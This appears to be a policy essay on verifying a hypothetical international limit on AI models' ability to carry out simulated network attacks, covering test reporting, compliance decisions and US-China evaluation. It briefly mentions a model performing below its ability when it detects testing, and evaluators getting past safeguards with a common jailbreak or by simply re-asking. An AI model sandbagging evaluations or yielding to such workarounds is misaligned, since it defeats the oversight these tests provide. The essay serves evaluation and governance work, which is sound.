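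Bilateral agreements would leave parties with different evidence. Canada might know that an American model had succeeded in 12 out of 100 simulated attacks, while Kenya knew only that testing had taken place. An agreement would work better if every party got the same basic report through the same channel, and allies could share more with each other.

### The smallest useful report

For the hypothetical clause, that basic report could fit on one page. Suppose evaluators have tested a model with its safeguards off and counted 4 successes in 100 attempts. Another party would need roughly the following:

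| Item | Entry in this example | What another party can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Model identifier | Fingerprints of the weights and the tested configuration | Whether customers later get the same model |
| Test version | Version number and fingerprint of the simulated network | Whether the evaluators used the agreed test |
| Settings | 100 million tokens per attempt, agreed tools, safeguards off | Whether the test was too weak |
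| Attempts | 100 planned, 100 started, 100 counted | Whether anyone discarded unwelcome runs |
| Successes | 4, none of them by cheating | Which side of the limit the result supports |
| Uncertainty | 95% confidence interval of 1.1% to 9.9% | How close the true rate could be to 10% |
| Tester | Name, test dates, level of access, who chose and paid it | Whether the tester had a stake in the result |

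Most of these items come from existing guidance. In its best-practice document, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to number each version of a test and to label their logs so that trial runs are not mistaken for final ones. The last row draws on *Audit Cards* (2025), a template for audit reports that covers how the auditors were selected, how they are paid and what resources they had.

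The report should state what the interval in the table covers. That interval describes only further attempts at the same simulated network, because the clause specifies just one. In the Canadian institute's example, by contrast, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, and the 95% interval of 74% to 89% describes how it might do on similar questions. The report should also mention any sign that the model detected that it was being tested, since it might then have performed below its ability.

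The other parties don't need the weights, the training data or the hidden passwords in the network, so the report can omit them. They also don't need the logs of the four successful attacks, which are the most dangerous part of the evidence, or details of how far the model got in the other 96. Prompts are a harder case, because other parties may need them to check for unequal effort. The evaluators could disclose them after release. They would keep the full logs and put a fingerprint of them in the report, so that nobody could alter the logs without detection before a dispute.

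This model is under the limit, so the exception for safeguards does not matter. A model with 30 successes would need a second entry with the version of the safeguards, the number of hours skilled attackers spent trying to get past them, and the number of times they got through. The entry could leave out the attackers' methods.

While the model is unreleased, the answer to Thurnherr's first question would probably be yes even for this short report, since it reveals a company's unannounced product. But it contains far less than the full results she had in mind, and nothing in it would help anyone build or misuse a model.

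The Canadian institute warns that a very rigid reporting format can encourage gaming. But a fixed form seems worth that risk for a single clause with a single test, because a missing entry would be obvious.

### Would a pass or fail be enough?

A developer might still ask why the other parties need any numbers, since the evaluators could hide how good the model was at hacking by reporting only that it had passed.

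The objection to sharing only a "pass" is that other bodies would have to trust the tester. A pass could mean 4 successes in 100 attempts, or none in 10, which is too few attempts to clear a model. Other bodies also couldn't tell whether the tester had used weak settings.

Supporters of pass-or-fail reporting can reply that a third body could repeat the test, so nobody has to take the tester's word for the result. This reply is good but incomplete. A tester that expects someone to check its work has a strong reason to be careful, and repeating the test can expose errors that no form would reveal.

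But the third body could not repeat the test properly without the model identifier, the test version and the settings, so it would need most of the one-page report anyway. It would also need the first body's numbers to interpret its own. Suppose it gets 14 successes in 100 attempts, which is in the range that supports neither compliance nor a breach. If the first body reported only a pass, the parties could not tell whether the two results conflict. If the first body reported 4 successes in 100 attempts, they could calculate how likely the gap is. With 18 successes in total and no real difference between the tests, the third body would get 14 or more of them only about 1.2% of the time. Something other than luck probably caused the gap, and the parties could start by comparing the settings.

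Repeating a test also depends on access. A developer or its government could grant access to one body and refuse the next, and the other parties would again have to trust the first body's results. A signed record from an enclave could show that those results were genuine, but not that the test was demanding enough.

The third body could also delay a release by another four weeks if it started only after reading the first report. Two bodies could test at the same time, at about twice the cost. The third body could avoid the delay by testing after release, but it would still need the developer's help to test the model with its safeguards off.

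## How test reports become a finding of compliance or breach

Even when two evaluation bodies send the parties complete and honest reports, it can remain unclear whether a state has kept its commitment. An agreement has to specify who produces the test results, who judges whether they show a breach, and who decides what follows. Drunk-driving cases divide these tasks between a forensic laboratory, which measures the alcohol in the driver's blood, and a court, which decides whether the driver broke the law and what the penalty is.

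Under the hypothetical clause on simulated network attacks, evaluators can measure the success rate and test the safeguards, but someone else has to judge whether the release was general and whether the party allowed it.

### Why evaluators may prefer not to judge

An evaluation body that relies on developers to grant access voluntarily could lose that access if it declares a developer's home government in breach. Testers under this pressure would probably call the evidence insufficient rather than file false reports. That judgment is hard to disprove because almost every AI test has some flaw.

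Professional caution could also make the institute reluctant to issue a finding. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) quotes a statement by UK AISI that evaluations cannot currently act as a "certification" that a system is safe. This does not rule out a finding under the clause, which would be a much narrower claim, but the institute might reasonably fear that the public would take it to mean the model is safe.

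Accusing another government is also a decision that ministers normally keep for themselves. A British government would be very unlikely to let UK AISI's scientists announce that the United States had broken a treaty.

### The nuclear inspectors' method

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) judges states roughly once a year. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes three streams of information behind each judgment. The first is the state's reports on its own nuclear material and facilities. The second is data the agency collects itself, mostly through inspections. The third is everything else, such as news reports, scientific papers and tips from other states. Analysts compare the streams, so a state that wants to hide something has to keep all three consistent.

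The agency limits its conclusion to what its access supports. If a state has accepted only the standard safeguards agreement, the agency normally concludes that the state's declared nuclear material stayed in peaceful use. To conclude that *all* of the state's nuclear material did so, it needs the wider access that an additional protocol provides. An AI network that tested only declared models would likewise have to limit its conclusions to those models.

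Even at the IAEA, the Board of Governors makes the final finding, not the inspectors. The inspectors report to the director general, who informs the Board, which has 35 member states. The Board decides most questions by a simple majority of those voting, and it can refer a state to the UN Security Council. In June 2025 it found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions.

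Under the standard safeguards agreement, the Board of the International Atomic Energy Agency can refer a state to the UN Security Council if it finds that the agency is "not able to verify" that no nuclear material has been diverted. The Board does not need proof of a weapon, so it can refer a state solely for blocking inspectors.

Krawec looks for AI counterparts to 24 of the IAEA's tools. She asks how complex each would be to build, whether it needs cooperation between states, who would want it, and how soon it could work. She discusses three in detail, and the last column below shows how those three would apply to the hypothetical clause.

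| IAEA tool | AI counterpart | Krawec's feasibility rating | Possible use under the clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source database | Collection of release announcements, papers, leaks and social media posts | High | Evidence that a release was general |
| Voluntary reporting | Developers publish more than they must, such as incidents and red-teaming results | Medium | A check on whether safeguards work outside the test |
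| Inventory of nuclear material | Confidential list of the hardware in a data centre | Low | Almost none, though a compute cap would need it |

The database scores high because nobody has to consent to it. The IAEA's version collects new items twice a day, and software tags them by country and estimates their relevance. Each analyst then checks the entries for a few assigned countries, which takes five minutes to an hour a day. An evaluation body could manage that workload. The hardware inventory scores low because it requires a central authority with the power to demand it.

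The feasible tools are also the easiest to evade. A developer decides what to report voluntarily and largely controls what the public learns about an unreleased model. The IAEA can use such information because it has inspections to compare it with. Krawec takes no position on whether AI needs its own IAEA, but she recommends combining open sources and voluntary disclosures with outside measurements or inspections. National evaluation bodies could supply some of those measurements or inspections.

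### The test-ban monitors' method

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty leaves the final judgement on whether an event was a nuclear test to its member states. The treaty's organization, which for now exists as a preparatory commission, collects data from stations that record vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans and the air, and radioactive particles. Its data centre in Vienna processes the recordings and sends member states both the data and lists of detected events. The centre can filter out events that look like ordinary earthquakes, but it does not declare that a state has tested a bomb.

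The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's monitoring stations detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. Governments decided what the data showed, and the UN Security Council imposed sanctions.

The treaty also lets a state request an on-site inspection of a suspicious event, based on the shared data, its own national technical means, or both. An executive council of 51 states has 96 hours to decide, and at least 30 must approve. No such inspection has taken place because the treaty has not entered into force. The United States and China are among the states that must still ratify it, which is a bad sign for an AI agreement that would need both.

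### Which method suits national evaluation bodies

The test-ban method fits the Network better. Its members already produce measurements, and they could send these to every party without claiming authority to judge anyone. Reporting "18 successes in 100 attempts" puts a body's relationship with developers at less risk than reporting "breach", although this advantage would shrink once everyone knew that 16 successes were enough to support a finding of breach.

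The IAEA's method depends on an international staff with a legal right of entry, and the Network has neither. If the ten members issued a joint conclusion about China, Beijing would see a verdict from ten foreign governments, several of them American allies. IAEA inspectors also come from individual countries, but they work for the agency and take no instructions from their governments.

The comparison with seismic monitoring is imperfect because evaluating a model takes judgement in a way that recording a seismic signal does not. Other states can reanalyse a seismic recording, but to check a low success rate they may need to run the model again. If each party judges compliance for itself, those with few experts will tend to follow an ally's judgement. Two parties could then reach opposite conclusions from the same report, with no procedure for resolving the disagreement.

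A mixed arrangement would probably work best. Evaluation bodies would produce the test results. A small secretariat employed by all the parties would compare these results with declarations and public information, as the IAEA does, and state where they agree or conflict. A council of the parties would then make the finding of compliance or breach. Neither the Network nor any other AI body has this structure.

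### Who would decide under the existing proposals

The AI proposals are much clearer about testing than about judging compliance. Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty that regulates models above a compute threshold. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how the Network could grow into an International AI Agency. The institution the leaders suggested in September 2026 is still only an idea.

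| Proposal | Who decides | Vote or standard of proof | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional treaty | The institutes judge the model, and states enforce | Institutes must be "convinced" that the risk is acceptable; no voting rule | States ensure that development pauses |
| International AI Agency | The agency monitors, but the plan does not settle who makes the finding | None given | States not found compliant cannot import the most advanced chips |
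| UN institution | Not settled | None given | States meet when models cross capability thresholds |

Under the conditional treaty, the institutes would also set the compute threshold and revise it. Scholefield and colleagues review other proposals with thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. Public evaluators would have grey-box or white-box access and would test models at intervals during development. Accredited private auditors could examine the developer's security and management.

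In their summary, Scholefield and colleagues give the network of institutes "authority to pause development". In the detailed provisions, the institutes determine that a model is too risky, and the states are responsible for pausing it. If a state refused, the breach would be its government's failure to act on the institutes' finding about the model. The proposal has no procedure for finding that breach and no penalty for it.

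It also leaves open how many institutes have to be convinced. Requiring all ten current members to agree would let one sceptical institute stop any model, while letting the developer's home institute decide alone would leave the others with little to do. Scholefield and colleagues note that institutes would probably have to recognise one another's results, since some may get deep access only to models from their own jurisdiction. That is practical, but a rival government would then have to accept the results of the developer's home institute, which it trusts least.

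Belfield's plan has five phases. Institutes first evaluate a new generation of models, then build shared systems for exchanging information and testing together. International AI summits then turn the best practice into standards. Monitoring begins with easy checks, such as whether companies have published the safety policies they promised, and data-centre audits and inspections come last. The joint exercises of 2025 belong to the second phase, and the Network has announced nothing resembling the monitoring phase. Belfield expects the process to take years or decades, and the IAEA took thirteen years from its founding to reach its model agreement on inspections.

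Under a separate chip agreement, participating states would refuse to sell large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state not judged compliant with the agency's standards. They could resume sales if it came into compliance. Stockpiles would not help the excluded state for long, because new generations of chips quickly make old ones uncompetitive. This is the most concrete penalty in any of the three proposals, but the United States would be almost immune to it as one of the main suppliers. Belfield thinks the agency is more likely to consist of US allies without China, which would leave the other leading AI power outside it.

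InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) reports that the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, would personally like a body similar to the IAEA within the UN. He left the form open to avoid putting off governments with reservations about the UN. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, sees the G7 and G20 as more focused forums for advancing the discussion. These positions don't settle who would make a finding of compliance or breach. A copy of the IAEA would also depend on the Security Council, where the United States and China could each veto any measure against itself.

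Crossing a capability threshold is not necessarily a breach. A meeting of states might be a sensible response to a powerful new model whose developer has followed every rule, but it is a weak response to a government that has broken the rules.

### Who has to prove what

Requiring the institutes to be "convinced" puts the burden of proof on the developer. Scholefield and colleagues contrast two positions on who should bear it. Luca Righetti recommends tests whose results would clearly persuade policymakers that a model is dangerous enough to justify a pause. His hypothetical example is a randomised trial of whether a model helps non-experts make a biological weapon. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to provide affirmative evidence of safety, as companies do in other high-risk industries, though they concede that nobody can yet explain how a model reaches its conclusions.

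Under the clause, the burden of proof determines what happens when a result is inconclusive, meaning between 5 and 15 successes in 100 attempts. If the developer bears the burden, it cannot release a model with an inconclusive result, and a model with a true success rate of 4%, comfortably within the limit, would fail to qualify in 37% of tests. If the accuser bears the burden, the developer can release a model with an inconclusive result, and a model at double the limit would avoid a finding of breach in 13% of tests.

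The burden of proof could reasonably fall on the developer before release and on the accuser afterwards. A few weeks' delay for more testing costs a company some money, but a finding of breach could damage relations between two governments. It should therefore need stronger evidence, covering the safeguards and the release as well as the success rate. Opening an investigation should need much less evidence, and two conflicting reports ought to be enough.

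The agreement should also distinguish results that are inconclusive by chance from those that are inconclusive because someone refused access. Repeating the test can resolve the first kind. For the second, the parties could adopt the IAEA's rule and let the council act when evaluators cannot verify compliance. Otherwise, a state that expected a bad result would do best to refuse access.

### One disputed model

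Suppose a developer has put a model on general sale. The evaluation body in the developer's home country reports 4 successes in 100 attempts with safeguards off, and a foreign body testing the same model reports 18. The first result supports a finding of compliance and the second a finding of breach. If the two tests were equivalent, the foreign body's count would exceed the home body's by this much only about once in 800 times.

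The developer says the foreign testers broke the rules by giving the model five times the permitted budget. The agreement allows "100 million tokens for the model". The home body ran one copy of the model. The foreign body's software let the model start four more copies of itself and share notes with them, and each copy had its own 100 million tokens. The foreign body replies that the limit applies to each copy and that real attackers would use as many copies as they could afford.

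The council could settle the case in this order:

1. **Compare the records.** Within a week, both bodies disclose their settings and logs to the secretariat, which checks that the fingerprints of the model and the test match. If the versions differ, the reports may not conflict at all.
2. **Repeat both tests.** A third qualified body, drawn by lot from those with no close tie to either side, makes 100 attempts with one copy and 100 with five.
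3. **State the agreed facts.** The three bodies write down what the tests established, without saying whether anyone broke the agreement.
4. **Interpret the rule.** The council, or a panel of lawyers and engineers that it appoints, decides whether the limit applies to each copy or to all of them together.
5. **Make the finding.** The council considers the safeguards, the nature of the release and the state's conduct, and then votes.

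The third body's single-copy tests would cost about $43,000. The others might cost up to five times as much, so the total would be roughly $250,000 at most, which is cheap for a dispute between governments.

Suppose the third body gets 3 successes with one copy and 19 with five. Then both original reports were accurate, and the extra copies explain the gap. No further test can settle the dispute, because the remaining disagreement is about what a phrase means. This is a good reason to keep evaluators out of the final decision.

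Each side has a fair argument. The token limit exists to make results comparable, and it would mean little if testers could multiply it by starting more copies. But the clause is meant to keep dangerous models off the market, and customers can run five copies as easily as one. A finding of compliance is probably better for this release, because the developer relied on a reasonable reading that its home body shared. For future releases, the council should count what customers can do and set a larger total budget.

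That would leave a model on sale that completes the attack in about 19% of attempts when it works with copies of itself. The council would therefore need the power to request better safeguards without first finding a breach. If it could act only by finding a state in breach, members worried about the model would be tempted to stretch the rule to cover it.

### Where the procedure could stall

The home government could refuse to let the third body in, or agree and then find reasons to delay. The White House's request to withhold new models from UK AISI shows how a government can obstruct access without openly rejecting cooperation. A fixed deadline for granting access would help. If the government missed it, the secretariat would report the refusal to the council as a separate issue.

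The developer could also replace the model while the parties argued. Unless the developer had to preserve the disputed version and its settings, the third body might have nothing relevant to test. The parties could also disagree about where to run the tests, because neither would want the other to control the computers. The UN's Scientific Advisory Board suggests neutral data centres that the parties build and guard jointly, and warns that secure enclaves are unlikely to withstand every state's attacks.

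Voting is harder to fix. If the council needs consensus, the accused state has a veto. If a simple majority is enough, a bloc of allies can condemn a rival on weak evidence. In an agreement with twelve parties, excluding the accused and the accuser leaves ten votes. A two-thirds rule would require seven of them, so four allies could protect a state that had clearly broken the agreement. The council could at least publish the agreed technical facts before the vote. Members could still vote for their allies, but the public could compare their votes with those facts.

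### After a finding of breach

Consequences need to be mild enough that governments will use them. Denying a country advanced chips because one model exceeded the limit would be far out of proportion, and the council would probably avoid a finding that triggered it. It would be better to start with an order to correct the problem, then suspend voting rights or access to shared test results, and keep trade measures for a state that refuses to cooperate or repeats the breach.

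Some evidence supports trade measures. Scholefield and colleagues cite research finding that treaties have worked better when they concern trade or finance and include enforcement mechanisms. They also describe a proposal by Robert Trager and others for an organisation that would certify whole jurisdictions. Certified states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. This would put more pressure on a country that exports AI services than a chip ban would, at least if that country already makes or controls the chips.

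If the United States or China were found in breach, the most likely penalty is that the other would stop observing the agreement. Both governments would know this, as would every smaller party that depended on their restraint, so the parties may prefer a quick repair to a formal finding. Under the clause, a developer could bring its model back into compliance by adding safeguards that block the attack. Evaluators would then have to test the new safeguards. If the weights were already public, the repair would come too late.

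## Checking states outside the network

The council in the disputed case could act because the developer's government had accepted its authority, which many governments might refuse to do. A party outside the Network has accepted the commitments but has no say in how members develop their methods. A member that is not a party helps develop the methods but has no obligations to the parties. A state that is neither has made no commitments and takes no part in the discussions.

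No binding agreement exists yet, so the nearest stand-in for being a party is having signed one of the 2026 declarations:

| | Signed the September call or the Paris declaration | Signed neither |
|---|---|---|
| **Network member** | Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, Singapore; Japan and the United Kingdom (on the Dutch list for Paris) | South Korea, United States |
| **Not a member** | Bahrain, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, South Africa, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates and others; Sierra Leone (on the Dutch list for Paris) | China |

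A party outside the Network, such as Norway, would be the easiest to deal with. The agreement could oblige it to admit qualified testers and give it a vote on the tests in return. Finland, Germany and the Netherlands already have an indirect voice in the Network through the EU's seat.

A Network member that stayed out of the agreement would be more awkward, especially if it were the United States. American evaluators would help write the methods for evaluations that other countries' developers had to pass, while American developers would not have to pass them. The parties would also have to send confidential reports only to one another and stop discussing them at Network meetings.

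With China, they would have neither a promise to enforce nor a colleague to ask.

### What evaluators can test without permission

A government's consent matters much less once a developer publishes a model's weights. Evaluators anywhere can download the model, remove its safeguards, fine-tune it and test it for as long as they like. They can also fingerprint the file themselves, so they know exactly which model they tested. They still lack the developer's private information, such as training data and internal test results.

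With a closed model, outside evaluators can only open an account and test what customers get. The developer can close the account or refuse customers from the evaluators' country.

Several leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, and President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI, the US evaluation body, to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models. In the first evaluation, from September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some of them private. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, while the American models complied with 8%, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

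The same announcement quotes the US commerce secretary saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. The measurements may be sound, but these remarks would give a Chinese official an easy excuse to ignore them.

CAISI examined Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking that November and DeepSeek V4 Pro the following April. In the V4 Pro evaluation, CAISI (2026) used nine benchmarks in five domains: hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It combined the results with a method from educational testing, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. The chance that a model solves a task is

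p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)),

where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. CAISI fits both numbers to the results and rescales ability so that every 200 points triple the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That gap of 460 points multiplies the odds by about 12.5, so GPT-5.5 should solve 93% of tasks that DeepSeek's model solves half the time.

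CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own figures implied a gap of about two months. The difference came largely from benchmarks missing from DeepSeek's report, including two that are not public. On one of these, which asks models to rewrite programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a public mathematics test, V4 Pro scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%.

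CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check its setup. Both precautions make bias less likely. But The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that CAISI's chart shows a widening gap between the two countries, while an independent index shows a fairly steady one.

### The British comparison

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compares DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 with closed models on hacking alone. The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. It also ran each model ten times on "The Last Ones", the 32-step simulated attack, with up to 100 million tokens per run.

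| Model | Short tasks | The 32-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Level with the best models released 4 months earlier | As far as a model released just under 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Level with a model released 5 months earlier | Not as far as a model released 7 months earlier |

UK AISI summarises this as a lag of 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. This slightly understates V4 Pro's lag, since on the long attack V4 Pro did worse than a non-frontier model released seven months earlier.

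UK AISI made no special effort to elicit the models' full abilities, so it probably underestimated both a little. It considers the long attacks weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has few of them. When a model stalls, as GLM-5.2 did after step 11, the result does not show whether it lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long task. UK AISI also warns that the results do not predict whether open-weight models will soon match the jump in ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

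The British estimate that V4 Pro lags by five months on short tasks does not contradict the American estimate of eight months, because CAISI averaged five subjects and allowed fewer tokens in its hacking tests. But a government could quote five months to make China look close behind, or eight to make it look far behind. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian argues that benchmarks would not settle how large a lead the United States needs before it accepts limits on its own developers, because perceived threats influence that judgement more.

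Under the hypothetical clause, only success rates would matter, not lags. Ten runs are too few to show that any model complies, but more would be cheap. A 100-million-token run cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, so 100 such runs would cost about $4,600 and $119, respectively.

### Eleven days with Kimi K3

The two institutes then jointly assessed Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026 with plans to publish its weights by 27 July. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) says the weights had not yet been published, so the evaluators probably used the model as customers. CAISI had reportedly been ordered in June to stop publishing its assessments. If so, the order either did not cover this assessment or was no longer in force.

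One of their tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 real vulnerabilities in part of Google's Chrome browser and measures how far a model gets towards exploiting them. Leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, while Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the last stage, running code of its choice on the target, but the strongest comparison models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. Kimi K3's safeguards did not block any of this work.

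Kimi K3 also completed a simulated attack on a network with no defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. A single success would not prove a breach of the 10% limit, however many attempts the testers made, because a model exactly at the limit has at least a 10% chance of succeeding at least once.

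The timing may be more useful to a verifier than the scores. When a developer offers a model as a service before publishing the weights, outsiders have a short period to test it and raise an alarm while the developer can still withdraw it. Moonshot's eleven days were less than half the time evaluators want, and nobody could have forced the company to wait. But China might accept a longer gap for its own reasons. A framework from Z.ai and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. Lee and Hedlin explain that a yellow model would go out in stages, to approved researchers or only as a hosted service, while evaluators assess its weights. The release of a red model would wait for a review.

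### What public models cannot reveal

CAISI's figure of eight months and UK AISI's of four to seven months both cover only the gap between released models. Neither figure would change if a Chinese developer had a much stronger unreleased model, or used one to help design the next.

Tests of downloaded weights also reveal little about the safeguards on a developer's own service. That service may filter requests, monitor users and ban accounts, none of which comes with the weights. It may also run a different version of the model.

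This matters less for open-weight models under the clause. Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but CAISI notes in its assessment of GLM-5.2 that users can get around such safeguards when they run the model themselves. UK AISI got past V4 Pro's occasional refusals just by asking again. An open-weight model over the 10% limit could therefore almost never qualify for the safeguards exception.

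For unreleased models, other governments would have to rely on national technical means, such as satellites and intelligence, along with public sources and whistleblowers. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes how an analyst could combine satellite images with data on a laboratory's power use, hiring, publications and supply movements. This might give a decent estimate of when a large training run took place, but it would not show whether the model could attack a computer network.

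A whistleblower could reveal internal test results. But someone in China who did so would take a grave personal risk, and the parties could offer little except a safe way to make contact and a place to live. The parties would also need to corroborate the account, since a rival government or a disgruntled employee could invent one.

Daley argues that more monitoring is not always better. He describes a loop in which a state that fears espionage restricts access, which makes others doubt its compliance and demand even more access. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. This was not their only disagreement, but the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections. The same loop could start between Washington and Beijing if each keeps improving its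 methods for studying the other from outside.

### Who tests models in China

A foreign evaluation body looking for a Chinese counterpart would find several candidates:

| Body | Role | Main difficulty as a counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Registers generative AI services and requires security assessments | Mainly a regulator of online content and data |
| CAICT, a research institute under the industry ministry | Testing and standards | No authority over releases |
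| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Evaluations; published a risk framework with Concordia AI in 2025 | Cannot compel developers |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Evaluations | On a US trade blacklist |
| Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | Building up its ability to evaluate models | Founded only in 2025 |
| China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) | Links institutions, including three of those above | Does not test models itself |

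Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* stresses that CnAISDA, the Chinese organisation that from abroad looks most like an evaluation body, is a network of existing institutions. Lee and Hedlin likewise find that China has no equivalent to CAISI, meaning a central, specialised body with a mandate for AI safety. Several ministries share oversight, and some lack technical skill. Many of the best experts work in institutes that cannot demand access to a company's models.

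The United States also has this gap between expertise and authority. Asia Society acknowledges that CAISI cannot demand access either. The Chinese state has far more power over its companies than the American government has, and officials from the CAC and the national planning commission have visited laboratories to discuss restricting the release of the most advanced models. But China lacks an office with both this power and the ability to run the tests.

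The parties would need both a Chinese technical institute to compare results with and a Chinese ministry that can make commitments. They could start from version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, an official document from September 2025 that grades risks and covers hacking, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control.

### What the two governments have discussed

Diplomats and White House staff led the first official US-Chinese talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. The talks did not continue after the change of administration in Washington, and Asia Society attributes this mainly to a lack of institutions with technical skill and authority. The only concrete understanding from that period was the November 2024 agreement that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

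Testing has since become a higher priority. In July 2026, the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, proposed that the United States and China share ways to test for dangerous new abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or evading human control. Officials could discuss some of this themselves and leave less sensitive subjects to Track II dialogues, in which experts meet without representing their governments. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025) had already called for more scientists in such meetings.

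Neither government appears to have announced the exchange of testing practices that Bessent expected.

Hacking may be the worst topic for the United States and China to start with. Asia Society suggests that nuclear and biological risks would be easier, because neither country wants those abilities to spread to others. The United States accuses China of breaking into American infrastructure and stealing technology, so an American expert who explained how to bring out a model's hacking ability might be training an attacker. The clause on simulated attacks could therefore be one of the hardest for the two governments to discuss, even though such attacks are convenient for evaluators to measure.

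Access to models is also contentious. Chinese researchers argue that they cannot properly assess the safety of models they cannot examine. In Washington, this argument can sound like a request for American technology.

### Why verification research is easier than joint testing

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) compares four areas of work by whether cooperation could advance dangerous AI in general, help a rival catch up, expose national secrets, or give someone a chance to do harm. It argues that rivals could cooperate more easily on researching verification methods and writing shared protocols than on shared infrastructure and evaluations.

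| Area | Main danger | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Verification research | Secret flaws in the tools; exposure of hardware details | Open development; rewards for finding flaws |
| Protocols | States bend standards to their own advantage | They mostly write down what everyone already knows |
| Infrastructure | Misuse of shared computers; hidden backdoors | Each side can see how the other uses a shared system |
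| Evaluations | Elicitation methods that improve a rival's models | Sticking to less sensitive subjects |

Elicitation is the main reason for the difference. Asking a model to "think step by step" began as a way to get better answers in tests, and developers later built the idea into their products. Sharing a good elicitation method may therefore help a rival improve its models. Hacking tests can also expose what a government knows about weaknesses in its own networks, and a joint exercise may give the other side privileged access to the models.

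A verification tool usually confirms a claim that both sides already know. If a developer declares how much computing a training run used, a method for checking that figure does not make the model more capable.

The comparison rests on argument and precedent, not measurements, and it concerns research on verification rather than use of the finished tools. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that inspectors using those tools in a data centre might learn a lot about its hardware and security. They also do not advise rivals to avoid all joint evaluations, because they think rivals can design benchmarks together and study whether tests are reliable with limited risk.

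The Chinese government would be unlikely to accept a verification tool that American engineers built alone, however good it was, but some joint work already exists. In November, Shih and colleagues, a group of Chinese and Western researchers, published a paper on how the two countries could develop verification methods that both would trust. They do not claim that the methods are ready, and they want public authorities and companies involved in further tests.

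Scientists could start working on verification before governments agree on anything. Daley cites the Group of Scientific Experts, which developed and tested ideas for monitoring nuclear tests for two decades before diplomats used them in the test-ban treaty. He thinks AI would need much shorter cycles of development and testing, and that the work could begin with parallel national or unofficial exercises.

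### Observers, exchanges and a neutral body

The Network could invite outsiders to attend as observers. This would take little effort, and Chinese and American evaluators would at least get to know one another. Asia Society reports that US officials, including CAISI's staff, have not engaged seriously with China's AI safety community even at international meetings. But the Network already publishes its best-practice document, so observers would mainly gain the chance to talk with members. China is also unlikely to be invited for now, because CAISI has promised to counter authoritarian influence in the Network.

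Reciprocal tests would produce more evidence. CAISI and CAICT could each download the same two open-weight models, one American and one Chinese, and run the same simulated attack 100 times on each. Neither would need the other's permission or have to reveal secrets. If CAISI counted 30 successes with the Chinese model and CAICT counted 12, they would know their methods differed and could look for the cause. Similar counts would give each side some reason to take the other's future reports seriously.

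Closed models would be much harder to check. The strongest American models are closed, so an exchange limited to published weights would cover the best models of several Chinese developers but none of the best American ones. China could fairly call that unequal. Secure enclaves might eventually help if the two sides could agree on which chip to use.

A neutral third body could do the tests that neither rival would let the other do. States without frontier laboratories have offered themselves for this role, but an American ally would not look neutral to China. China has promoted a World AI Cooperation Organization with its headquarters in Shanghai, which would not look neutral to the United States. Daley suggests a technical secretariat that both governments run together. It would receive narrowly defined records, and the inspected side could check what the secretariat collected, kept and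 passed on. He calls this property "filterability" and admits that nobody knows whether it would work against a hostile state.

### Making market access depend on certification

All of these methods need the outside state's cooperation. Trade restrictions could put pressure on a state that refuses. Robert Trager and others have proposed restricting AI imports from countries without certification. The EU's AI Act already works a little like this, since foreign developers must follow it to sell models in the EU.

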